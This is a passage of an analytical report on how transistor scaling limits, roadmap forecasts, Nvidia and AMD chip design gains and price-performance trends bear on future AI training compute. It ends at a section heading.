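Forecasts of the end of shrinking have a poor record. Since 2016, industry roadmaps have predicted it for about 2021, then 2024, then 2028, and TSMC still has smaller nodes planned for 2028 and 2029. The forecasts are still useful because most rest on real physical limits and they went wrong in similar ways.

### Which physical limit binds first

The best-known limit is tunnelling. An electron can pass through a barrier only a few atoms thick even when it lacks the energy to get over it, so a transistor with a short enough channel would never switch off. *Predicting GPU Performance*, by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists published size limits between about 0.5 and 3 nm for different parts of the transistor, including 3 nm for the length of the gate, 1.3 nm for the insulator under it, and 0.7 nm for the width of a fin.

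Ordinary leakage stops the gate from shrinking well before that. When the two ends of the channel are close together, the voltage at one end partly opens the channel whatever the gate does. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS, therefore puts the shortest practical gate at about 12 nm in *More Moore* (2020). The contact beside the gate needs about 14 nm, because a narrower one would have too much resistance. IRDS expects the gate pitch to stop shrinking at 38 nm, including 12 nm for the two insulating spacers. TSMC's gate pitch is 48 nm on N3E and probably on N2, so it could shrink by only about 10 nm more.

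Wires have a similar problem. Copper needs a lining to keep it from spreading into the insulator, and the lining does not shrink in proportion. If the lining is 2 nm thick on each side, a 12 nm wire has 8 nm of copper across its width, but an 8 nm wire has only 4 nm. Electrons also scatter more often in thin copper. IRDS describes the resistance of the finest wires as rising exponentially. The insulation between wires also breaks down more easily as they get closer together.

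Random differences between transistors limit SRAM more than logic. They also make some replacement materials less attractive. In compound semiconductors, a small change in the thickness of a 5 to 6 nm channel shifts the transistor's turn-on voltage much more than it would in silicon.

Lithography also adds randomness. A photon of EUV light has about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. At 60 millijoules per square centimetre, a dose ASML has reported for contact holes 40 nm apart, about 16,000 photons land on a hole 20 nm square, and the photoresist absorbs only some of them. By chance, a few holes among billions merge with a neighbour or fail to open. IRDS's *Lithography* (2022) notes that such defects are far more common than a normal distribution would predict.

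A factory can reduce these defects by using more light, but each exposure then takes longer unless the light source becomes brighter. Random exposure therefore makes shrinking more expensive before making it impossible. If a feature becomes 20% smaller in both directions, keeping the same number of photons per feature requires 1 ÷ 0.8² = 1.56 times the dose. IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) projects that the dose will have to triple over four nodes.

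Heat limits how fast transistors can run. The 2020 roadmap projects that chip area will fall by 28% per node on average, while the energy of each switching event will fall by only about 11%. At the same clock speed, each node would produce about 24% more heat per square millimetre than the one before (0.89 ÷ 0.72). To keep heat per square millimetre constant, the average clock speed would have to fall to 0.8 GHz by 2034, compared with 3.1 GHz in 2020 at normal voltage.

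At current dimensions, the space needed for the gate and its contact is the first limit on shrinking logic, and mismatch between transistors is the first limit on shrinking SRAM. N3E's logic footprint is 1,104 nm². The roadmap's smallest planned pitches, 38 and 16 nm, would reduce it to 608 nm², so shrinking the pitches could raise logic density only about 1.8-fold. Any further increase would have to come from better cell layouts or stacked transistors.

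### An end date that keeps moving

The last ITRS, dated 2015 and published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because shrinking them further would not be economical, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). HPCwire reported that the roadmap still maintained that Moore's law would continue and criticized how often people had announced its death. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) explains that manufacturers were expected to keep raising density by layering transistors vertically.

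Shrinking did not stop in 2021. Between N5 in 2020 and N3E in 2023, TSMC reduced its metal pitch by 18% and its gate pitch by 6%. The forecast's economic reasoning was more accurate than its date, since cost per transistor has fallen little since N5, if at all. No company yet mass-produces logic with one transistor on top of another, so the expected replacement for shrinking is late.

In 2017 an IRDS white paper moved the date to 2024. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* quotes its reasons, which the 2020 edition also gives: the gate cannot go below about 12 nm, and there is no room for the contact. The white paper forecast a final gate pitch of 24 nm. By 2020, IRDS had moved the end to about 2028 and raised the final gate pitch to 38 nm, so the later date did not reflect more optimism about how small transistors would get.

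The 2020 edition says that "ground rule scaling is expected to slow down and saturate around 2028". Ground rules are the smallest pitches and gaps a process allows. Epoch AI quotes the same sentence from the 2022 edition, so the date was the same after two years of new data. The 2022 lithography chapter gives the dimensions behind this forecast.

| Year | Node name | Gate pitch | Metal pitch | Half-pitch | Layers of transistors |
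|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "3 nm" | 48 nm | 24 nm | 12 nm | 1 |
| 2025 | "2.1 nm" | 45 nm | 20 nm | 10 nm | 1 |
| 2028 | "1.5 nm" | 42 nm | 16 nm | 8 nm | 1 |
| 2031 | "1.0 nm" | 40 nm | 16 nm | 8 nm | 2 |
| 2034 | "0.7 nm" | 38 nm | 16 nm | 8 nm | 4 |
| 2037 | "0.5 nm" | 38 nm | 16 nm | 8 nm | 6 |

The footprint falls by 42% between 2022 and 2028, then by only another 10% by 2037, while the numbers in the node names keep shrinking at the usual pace.

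The first row was accurate, since N3E's half-pitch is 11.5 nm. The second row's gate pitch was too optimistic, since TSMC probably left it at 48 nm in N2. In 2023, Gargini still expected a half-pitch of 8 nm around the end of the decade and described the next decade of scaling as "completely under control". A later edition of the roadmap moved 8 nm from 2028 to 2033 and put 7 nm in 2034. Even if the new date for 8 nm holds, the half-pitch will shrink by only about 3.6% a year from N3E, compared with the 6.5% implied by the 2022 edition and the classical rate of 11% to 16%.

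### A plateau, or less need to shrink

The delay looks like a plateau if the pitches stopped shrinking because it had become too difficult. The gate pitch is close to its projected minimum, finer wires conduct poorly, and TSMC has put off high-NA EUV because of its cost. A five-year slip in the target between editions is also what one would expect from a technology approaching its limit.

The roadmap instead says pitch scaling may be slowing because design-technology co-optimisation and advanced packaging have reduced the need for it. Backside power is one of its examples.

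Printing ability does not seem to be the obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *Imec patterns first logic and DRAM transistors using High-NA litho tools* reports that imec printed 9.5 nm metal lines at a 19 nm pitch in a single exposure. IRDS's *Executive Summary* (2021) has a chart titled "Metal pitch scaling exceeding expectation in 2020!" Manufacturers could make finer wires than they currently sell, but the wires would cost more and conduct worse.

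The two explanations are compatible, because chipmakers chose the cheaper way to raise density, and that was no longer shrinking the pitches. A forecast depends on how long the other ways of raising density keep working. Cheng, Lin and colleagues warn in *The Scope and Challenges of Scaling in Advanced Technologies* of a "pin density wall", where cells become so small that wires have too few places to connect to them. The delay was a choice if the pitches start shrinking again when chipmakers reach that wall, and a plateau if they don't.

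Imec's plans suggest the gate pitch will not shrink much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, the A7 generation of 2033 still has a gate pitch of 42 nm, but its cells are only about 80 nm tall because the transistors are stacked. Leaked dimensions for N2 give a gate pitch of 48 nm and a cell height of 130 nm. A7 would be about 1.9 times as dense as N2, with the shorter cells contributing a factor of 1.6 and the gate pitch only 1.14. Density would therefore grow 8% to 9% a year, slightly faster than TSMC's current pace.

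### Epoch AI's model of GPU performance

In 2022 Epoch AI tried to turn a size limit into a limit on computing speed. It used data on 1,948 GPUs, the graphics processors that also do most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. The researchers started with 21 features of each chip and kept those that correlated with speed, changed steadily over time and had a plausible causal effect. A statistical test that penalises complicated models then favoured just two of them, the number of cores and the process size in nanometres. The fitted equation is:

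log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

Speed here means 32-bit arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), not counting those done by the special matrix circuits called tensor cores. Doubling the number of cores raises speed by 89%, and halving the process size raises it by 32%. The two variables together explain 95.0% of the variation in the logarithm of speed, and the number of cores alone explains 93.6%.

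The second part of the model projects both variables forward until they hit a limit. Process size had been halving every 4.8 years. Epoch AI set a floor near 0.7 nm, slightly more than the size of a silicon atom, and drew the limit from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nm. Once process size reaches its limit, a chip can gain cores only if each core uses fewer transistors. The lowest figure in the data was about 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for GPUs used in machine learning was about 2.4 million. The model also draws the minimum number of transistors per core from a distribution.

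The researchers ran the projection 1,000 times. The median run reached the size limit in about 2030 and the core limit in about 2033. In these runs, progress ended between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model leaves out 3D stacking, does not treat heat as a separate limit, and assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the past rate until they stop.

#### Node names as lengths

The weak point is process size, which is just the number in the node's name. In the IRDS table, the "0.7 nm" node of 2034 has a half-pitch of 8 nm and a gate pitch of 38 nm, both far larger than an atom. Node names can also go below Epoch AI's floor, and imec's roadmap already includes a "0.3 nm" node.

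Epoch AI acknowledged the problem, calling process size a "made-up term". It argues that process size closely tracked the smallest real dimension of a transistor, either the gate length or the fin width, even after the switch to FinFETs. Its data also included few FinFET GPUs, so a trend based on real dimensions would have been less reliable. One dimension can also reach its limit while others keep shrinking.

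That defence works for describing the GPUs in the data, but it is much weaker for a forecast. Any two quantities that fall steadily over 15 years will correlate, and the model depends on the relationship holding until the limit is reached. The relationship has not held for density, which rose far less from N7 to N2 than the node names imply.

Node names have kept pace with Epoch AI's trend, which starts from 5 nm in 2021 and reaches 1.5 nm in about 2029. TSMC plans its "1.4 nm" process for 2028. The model could therefore look accurate around 2030 because of how processes are named, while the transistors were still far from the limit the model describes.

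#### The ceiling and current chips

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card from January 2025, is rated at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. It therefore passed the low end of Epoch AI's range on a process from TSMC's 5 nm family. With the card's 21,760 cores and a process size of 5 nm, the equation gives only 0.6 × 10¹⁴. The difference is due to clock speed, since the equation's result corresponds to about 1.4 GHz and the card runs at up to 2.4 GHz.

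The RTX 5090 has about 4.2 million transistors per core. If designers could cut that to 1.35 million, the median of Epoch AI's second limit, the same chip could hold three times as many cores and run at about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s without smaller transistors. Such a chip would be difficult to cool, but the bottom of the range was clearly too low. The top of the range is still almost ten times as fast as the RTX 5090.

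32-bit speed is also the wrong measure for AI. Nvidia's H100 reaches about 0.67 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but its tensor cores do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is already the top of Epoch AI's range. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to when AI processors will stop improving.

### Veedrac's case that much room remained

Epoch AI also cites a more optimistic forecast from 2021, in which the online writer Veedrac argued that a 20- to 100-fold improvement in transistor density was likely achievable. Veedrac noted that density had doubled about every 2.5 years for 50 years, and that people had wrongly announced the end of the trend many times. Veedrac accepted that it could still stop suddenly, as Dennard scaling had, but argued that any new warning needed better evidence than the old ones.

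The 20-fold figure came from the IRDS, which Veedrac read as implying about 1 billion transistors per square millimetre in 2028, compared with about 50 million for Nvidia's GPUs at the time. Stacking would allow many more transistors, with roughly 100 trillion in a hypothetical block 30 mm square and 4 mm thick containing 100 layers of logic. Cooling channels could remove the heat. If shrinking did stop, companies could still spend far more on chips. Veedrac was less optimistic about DRAM but expected one of many new memory technologies to replace it.

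Logic will fall well short of the 2028 figure. TSMC's A14, planned for that year, should have 283 to 310 million transistors per square millimetre in its densest logic cells. If density grows 6% to 8% a year, it would reach a billion without stacking in the mid to late 2040s.

Veedrac graded the forecast four years later and found a stark lack of progress in density. Logic was still shrinking, but the evidence favoured those who had said Moore's law was in trouble. Veedrac's clearest admission was that the stall in SRAM should have been recognised as critical at the time. A single trend line for transistor density had hidden the difference between logic and memory.

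DRAM surprised Veedrac in the other direction by continuing to double in density about once a decade, while little more had been heard of most of the proposed replacements. Veedrac concluded that having ten candidate technologies helps less than it seems, because new nanotechnologies rarely reach production, and that the most ordinary solution is usually the most likely. The prediction about spending came true. The prediction that AI performance would follow transistor density could not be graded, because specialised circuits had made performance rise much faster than density.

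### What the forecasts got wrong

All of these forecasts expected an old trend to continue until a limit or a new technology took over. The ITRS predicted that shrinking would stop in 2021, Epoch AI's projections follow a straight line and then bend, and Veedrac expected the roadmap's pace to last until about 2028. Density growth instead slowed to 6% to 8% a year, less than Veedrac expected, but continued past the dates the pessimists gave for its end.

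They also relied on one number for a technology made of several parts. The shrinking of gate pitch, metal pitch, cell height and SRAM cells has slowed at different times, so a forecast can be right about one of them but wrong about "transistors" as a whole. More specific forecasts have done better. Gargini notes that engineers predicted the power limit on processor speed as early as 1989, and processors reached it in 2003.

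Forecasts of when stacked logic will take over have moved later. The ITRS put it after 2021, the IRDS put it around 2028, and imec now puts it in 2033. Forecasters also underestimated smaller changes to cells and wiring, which kept density rising without a new kind of transistor.

Agreement between the forecasts is weaker evidence than it appears. Veedrac took the 2028 density from the IRDS, and Epoch AI cites both Veedrac and the IRDS. Several forecasts of a date around 2028 or 2030 may therefore be based on the same roadmap.

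Forecasts of the physical limits have changed less than forecasts of the end date. The 2017 white paper and the 2020 edition both give a minimum gate length of 12 nm, although their end dates differ by four years. A forecaster can therefore start from the dimensions and apply the current growth rate. The roadmap's final gate pitch of 38 nm and imec's cell height of 80 nm give an area of 3,040 nm², about half of N2's 6,240 nm². Halving the area would double logic density, which at 6% to 8% growth a year would take until about 2035 to 2038. This doubling depends on stacked transistors, and growth could slow sooner if they are late. Further changes to the cells could also extend growth, as they have before.

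## Working out how much of AI chip progress comes from smaller transistors

AI processors have improved much faster than transistors have shrunk. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the company's 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, after inflation. Performance therefore rose by about 80% a year, while transistors per square millimetre in the same chips rose by about 20% a year. To project AI computing power, we have to know how much of the gain came from the manufacturing process and how much from changes that designers can make only once.

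### Splitting the gain from the P100 to the GB300

A processor's speed is the product of four quantities:

Speed = transistors per mm² × silicon area × clock cycles per second × operations per transistor per cycle

The ratio between two chips splits in the same way, as the table shows for four generations of Nvidia processors. The P100 figures are for the plug-in card in Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016). The A100 and H100 figures come from Smith's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* (2024), and most of the GB300 figures come from Nvidia. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and leave out the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.

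| Chip | Process | Area | Transistors | Density (million per mm²) | 16-bit speed | Power | Operations per cycle per million transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 nm | 610 mm² | 15.3 billion | 25 | 18.7 | 250 W | 0.9 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 826 mm² | 54.2 billion | 66 | 312 | 400 W | 4.1 |
| H100 | 5 nm family | 814 mm² | 80 billion | 98 | 990 | 700 W | 6.3 |
| GB300 | 5 nm family | about 1,600 mm² | 208 billion | about 130 | 2,500 | 1,400 W | about 6.3 |

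The GB300 consists of two large pieces of silicon, called dies, that work as one processor. Nvidia has not published their size, but Smith estimates that each is somewhat over 800 mm². The clock speed of 1.9 GHz is also an estimate. It implies that each of the chip's 640 matrix units does 2,048 operations per cycle, which is plausible because designers usually choose a power of two.

A chip can do more operations per second at lower arithmetic precision, meaning with fewer bits in each number, so Epoch AI multiplies the speed by the number of bits. The P100 scores 9.34 × 32 = 299 and the GB300 scores 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, which gives the factor of 200. If a chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long, its score stays the same. The GB300 is six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, rather than four times, which adds a factor of 1.5.

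| Factor | Change | Ratio | Share of the gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 25 to 130 million per mm² | 5.2 | 31% |
| Silicon area | 610 to 1,600 mm² | 2.6 | 18% |
| Clock speed | 1.3 to 1.9 GHz | 1.5 | 7% |
| Matrix units and other design changes | 0.9 to 6.3 operations per cycle per million transistors | 6.7 | 36% |
| Extra speed with 4-bit numbers | score of 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.5 | 8% |
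| Total | | about 200 | 100% |

The design factor is what remains once the other factors are removed, so it includes everything the published figures do not explain. Matrix units probably account for most of it. But the P100 was also built for scientific computing and used many transistors for 64-bit arithmetic, which AI does not need. Part of the 6.7 therefore comes from dropping circuits rather than improving them.

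Smaller transistors don't account for all of the density factor either. Density rose by about a third from the H100 to the GB300, although both use versions of TSMC's 5 nm technology. The estimates of die size matter less. If each of the GB300's dies were 858 mm², the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, the density factor would be 4.8 instead of 5.2. The Register's *Nvidia's Tesla P100 has 15 billion transistors, 21TFLOPS* (2016) lists the faster P100 module at 10.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Starting from that module would reduce the total gain from 200 to 177.

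Peak speed also overstates the gain for many real programs. The GB300 can read its memory only 11 times as fast as the P100, so any calculation limited by memory speed has sped up much less than 200-fold.

### Why published splits disagree

The shares in the table are logarithmic because ordinary shares depend on the order in which the factors change. If density changes first, it raises speed from 1 to 5.2, which is about 2% of the total increase from 1 to 200. If density changes last, it raises speed from 38 to 200, which is 81% of the total increase. Density's logarithmic share is 31% in either order.

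The factors interact, so their contributions cannot be fully separated. For example, the number of matrix units that fit on a chip depends partly on the precision, because a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, gives smaller transistors much less credit. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), he divided a 1,000-fold gain over ten years into factors of about 16 from shorter numbers, 12.5 from complex instructions, 2.5 from the manufacturing process and 2 from skipping zeros. The Next Platform split the same gain into 4 from precision, 100 from architecture and 2.5 from the process and faster clocks. They count precision differently. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes numbers a quarter as long, but the energy of a multiplication falls with the square of the length, so Dally counts 16.

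In a later talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), Dally extended the comparison to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years. Shorter numbers contributed a factor of 32, the second die a factor of 2 and the process a factor of only 3, which is 13% of the gain on a log scale. Dally measures the process by performance per watt, whereas the table above uses density.

The GB300 draws 5.6 times as much power as the P100, so its performance per watt rose 36-fold. If the process contributed at most a factor of 3 to that rise (an upper limit because Dally's comparison starts from an older node than the P100's), its share of the 200-fold performance gain is at most 21%. The density method gives a higher share because it also counts transistors that a data centre can run only by supplying more power and cooling.

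If we count plain operations, without Epoch AI's correction for precision, the total gain is about 1,600-fold. The process then accounts for 22% by density and at most 15% by energy. Smaller transistors therefore explain between a seventh and a third of the progress from the P100 to the GB300. The density figure is better for forecasts limited by wafer supply, while performance per watt matters more when electricity is the limit.

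### Trends in speed, efficiency and price

A growth rate based on two chips can be unrepresentative, so it helps to compare it with trends across many chips. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% a year. An introduction to Epoch AI's hardware database gives about 20% a year for raw operations. Both figures exclude the additional gains from matrix units and new number formats.

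Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that energy efficiency doubles every two years. From the P100 to the GB300, 16-bit speed per watt rose at close to the same rate, about 42% a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that efficiency doubled only every three years.

Price-performance has the longest record. Epoch AI found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years in a dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers used, but that sample had only 26 chips, and the difference was not statistically significant.

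| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw operations per second | about 20% | 3.8 years |
| 16-bit speed | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Performance per watt, leading AI chips | 40% | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar, all GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last row covers the chips companies bought, weighted by spending, and uses the bit-adjusted score. The 90% confidence interval for its growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year, because most of the money went to the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. A forecaster using only one of these periods would have predicted either near-stagnation or a doubling every year.

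Smaller transistors explain little of that jump, because Blackwell and the H100 belong to the same family of nodes. Yet the GB200 delivers 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar and the GB300 2.33 times.

The GB300's lead over the GB200 comes entirely from 4-bit arithmetic. The two are equally fast with 8-bit numbers, and the GB300 costs about 13% more. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed would lower that to about 31% a year. A company that trains its models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers has therefore gained less than the 40% figure implies.

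Prices add another distortion. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, but Nvidia's at the selling price, which includes a large profit. If buyers shifted from Nvidia to in-house chips, measured performance per dollar would rise without any technical progress.

Over the longer period, the GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 for 5.5 times the price, or 2.5 times as many transistors per dollar. The rest of the 37-fold gain in performance per dollar came from an increase of about 15 times in performance per transistor. The cost per transistor is now roughly flat from node to node, so even the factor of 2.5 will be hard to repeat.

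### Which gains can happen again

Transistor density can keep rising, though more slowly. It rose 5.2-fold in the nine years to the GB300. At 7% a year, the middle of the current range for TSMC's nodes, it would rise only 1.8-fold in the next nine. For a second 200-fold gain in that time, other improvements would have to contribute a factor of about 110.

There is little room left to lower precision. Going from 32 bits to 4 halved the length of the numbers three times, and only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. A 4-bit number can take just 16 values. To keep results accurate, Nvidia's format stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. Part of the gain in 4-bit speed also came from making other formats slower. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a fall in 8-bit integer speed from 4.5 to 0.3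 quadrillion operations per second.

Matrix units have also delivered most of the gains they can. For an ordinary instruction, a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch the instruction and its data, and 1.5 picojoules to do the arithmetic. A matrix instruction does 128 operations at once, which cuts the total energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to about 1. Dally puts the remaining overhead in current GPUs at 11%, so eliminating it would save only another 10% of the energy. In the table of four chips, operations per transistor per cycle also level off, rising more than fourfold from the P100 to the A100, by half from the A100 to the H100, and hardly at all from the H100 to the GB300.

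Single dies cannot grow much either. The P100's die was 610 mm², which left room for a 40% increase before the 858 mm² limit, and Nvidia has used nearly all of that room. To go further, a company has to join several dies in one package, and it can keep adding dies this way. AMD's MI455X has four compute dies stacked on two larger ones, according to 凤凰网's *AMD展示最强AI加速器MI455X* (2026).

Packaging dies together makes a processor bigger but not more efficient. Two dies need twice the wafer area of one and, at the same clock speed and voltage, about twice the power. The supply of packages can also run short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names advanced packaging and HBM, not logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

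The share of progress that comes from smaller transistors should grow as the one-off gains run out, and Nvidia's next processor, Rubin, is an early sign of this. Rubin uses TSMC's N3P process and has 336 billion transistors, 62% more than the GB300, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* lists its speed for training with 4-bit numbers as 35 quadrillion operations per second, 2.3 times the GB300's. The extra transistors account for 57% of that gain on a log scale. Both chips have two large dies, so most of the increase in transistors probably comes from density.

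### How far design can replace a newer node

*Defying Moore* offers a direct test of how much a new node helps when the design stays the same. Its model divides a program's running time into parts limited by computing, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and a smaller process does nothing for memory bandwidth. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm makes the computing part 14.5 times as fast. If computing takes up 64% of the time, bandwidth 26% and delays 10%, the whole program speeds up by:

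1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

If bandwidth stayed the same, even infinitely fast computing circuits could not raise this above about 3.8. From 7 nm to 3 nm, the modelled gain for language models is only 1.45-fold.

*Defying Moore* then compares simulated 12 nm chips with Nvidia's real ones. The smaller design matches the A100's peak speed on 498 mm² of silicon, about 60% of the A100's area, and trains a standard set of AI models 2.2 times as fast on average. It trains faster because it moves data more efficiently, so its arithmetic units spend less time idle.

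A 12 nm chip that used this approach and matched the H100's peak speed would be too large to print as a single die. The largest printable chip reaches 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 756 trillion for the version of the H100 used for comparison. In the simulation, it still trains models 1.1 times as fast as the H100 on average, but it is slower on BERT, the language model in the test and the one most similar to today's large models. The simulation also assumes efficient software, which new chip designs often lack.

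Chips on the market support the more modest claim that a good design can offset a one-node lead. Blackwell does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 for 1.7 times the power, so Nvidia improved efficiency by about 46% without a new node. AMD says its MI455X, whose compute dies use N2, peaks at about 40 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. That is only 15% more than the 35 quadrillion of Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the older N3P node.

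### Phones get new nodes first

Nvidia's main AI processors have reached each node after Apple's phones, and the delay grew for a decade.

| Node | First iPhone | Nvidia's AI processor | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | September 2015 | P100, 2016 | less than 1 year |
| 7 nm | September 2018 | A100, May 2020 | 1.7 years |
| 5 nm family | October 2020 | H100, late 2022 | about 2 years |
| 3 nm family | September 2023 | Rubin, due in the second half of 2026 | about 3 years |

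This is partly because defects in a new process reduce the yield of large dies most, so Nvidia gains more by waiting. The Next Platform wrote in 2024 that Nvidia had been unable to use TSMC's 3 nm process for Blackwell because the process still had problems, and that the chips were probably bigger and hotter as a result.

The order may now be reversing, with AI chips getting new nodes before phones. AMD presented the MI455X in July 2026 (Rißka, *AMD Instinct MI455X vorgestellt*), about eight months after N2 entered volume production and two months before the first iPhone with an N2 chip. However, chips are presented before they are delivered, and AMD may just adopt new nodes faster than Nvidia. TSMC's plans also suggest a reversal. Tom's Hardware describes a roadmap with a new node for phones every year and one for AI processors every two years, starting with A16 and then A12. *Apple, Nvidia,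 and TSMC* (Hutcheson, 2026) calls this the first such split since the industry published its first roadmap in 1992.

A constant delay behind phone chips makes AI chips less dense at any given date but does not change how fast their density grows. If density grows by 7% a year, AI chips that are three years behind are about 18% less dense than the newest phone chips. When the delay shrinks, the density of AI chips temporarily grows faster than that of the newest nodes. A16 should be roughly 20% denser than N3P, the node used for Rubin. If Nvidia's first A16 processor arrives two years after Rubin, the density of Nvidia's AI chips will grow by about 10% a year over that period, but that pace cannot continue once Nvidia has caught up.

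If A14 enters volume production in late 2028 and AI chips follow two to four years later, as Nvidia's have since 7 nm, AI chips would reach A14's density between late 2030 and late 2032. But A12, the version of A14 that TSMC intends for AI, is due in 2029. If customers adopt it within a year, AI chips with that density could arrive in 2030.

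## Estimating what a plateau would do to AI training compute

If AI chips stopped delivering more computing per dollar, companies could still train larger models by buying more chips. With spending growing at its recent pace, a complete stop would delay the training compute expected in 2030 by about a year. Once spending growth slows, the delay would be much longer.

### How the growth rates fit together

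Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. It also reports that each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before, and that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023.

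Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2, which is close to the measured 5, although the trends cover different years. The calculations below use 1.43 instead of 1.49 so that the product is 5. The value 1.43 is within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66.

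On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 78% of the growth in training compute and better price-performance for 22%. From Nvidia's P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose 37-fold while transistors per dollar rose 2.5-fold, about a quarter of the gain on a log scale. Cheaper transistors therefore account for only 5% to 6% of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise found that most growth since 2018 came from running more chips at once, with smaller contributions from longer runs and faster chips.

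Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips because each run uses a small part of the world's stock. In 2025, the largest runs used about 2.5% of installed AI computing power while they were under way. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and the stock grows 2.5-fold, that share would double every year, reaching 20% in 2028, 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030.

No company is likely to get 40% of the world's AI computing power for a single training run. Unless chip supply grows faster, growth in training compute will therefore have to slow towards 2.5-fold a year by about 2029. Better price-performance would then account for 39% of the growth instead of 22%.

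### Three cases with fast spending growth

The table starts at the end of 2026 and assumes that spending on the largest training run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year. In the middle case, price-performance loses the quarter of its growth that came from cheaper transistors and improves 1.31-fold a year. This may be slightly pessimistic, because TSMC's transistor density now grows only about 7% a year, and losing that factor of 1.07 would still leave a 1.34-fold improvement.

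| Case | Price-performance per year | Training compute per year | Total growth by end of 2030 | Total growth by end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling continues at its recent rate | 1.43× | 5× | 625× | 2 million× |
| Density stops, design gains continue | 1.31× | 4.6× | 440× | 900,000× |
| All price-performance gains stop | 1× | 3.5× | 150× | 79,000× |

If only density stopped improving, training compute would be about 30% lower by the end of 2030, a gap that growth would close in three months. If all price-performance gains stopped, training compute would be lower by a factor of 4.2, a delay of just over a year.

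The effect on the models would be smaller still. OpenAI found in 2020 that ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 11%, according to Sarah Constantin's 2023 *Asterisk* essay *The Transistor Cliff*. By that rule, training with 4.2 times less compute would raise the loss by about 7%, though nobody can reliably translate that into lost abilities.

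The 2035 column mainly shows that spending cannot keep growing at this rate. A run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost $150 billion in 2030 and $79 trillion in 2035, more than half of the world's current annual output. Reaching even the 2030 figures would require chip supply to grow faster than it does now, since a single run would otherwise take up most of the world's AI chips.

### The same cases when spending slows

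Suppose spending on the largest run grows 3.5-fold a year through 2028 and 1.2-fold a year after that. The last two columns show how much longer it takes to reach the compute that the first case reaches at the end of 2035.

| Case | Growth by end of 2030 | Growth by end of 2035 | Delay with slow spending | Delay with fast spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance continues at 1.43× | 74× | 1,090× | none | none |
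| Density stops, design gains continue | 52× | 500× | 1.7 years | 0.5 years |
| All price-performance gains stop | 18× | 44× | 18 years | 2.6 years |

If price-performance stops improving entirely, training compute in 2035 will be 25 times lower than it would otherwise be, however fast spending grows. Companies can make up that loss in under three years if their spending grows quickly, but they need 18 years if it grows 20% a year.

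Node progress therefore matters about three times as much after spending slows. In the slow-spending case, price-performance accounts for 66% of the growth in compute after 2028. Cheaper transistors account for about 16%, compared with 5% to 6% today. The date spending slows matters more than the date of any coming node for a forecast to 2030, but both matter for a forecast to 2035 or later.

### More wafers in place of smaller transistors

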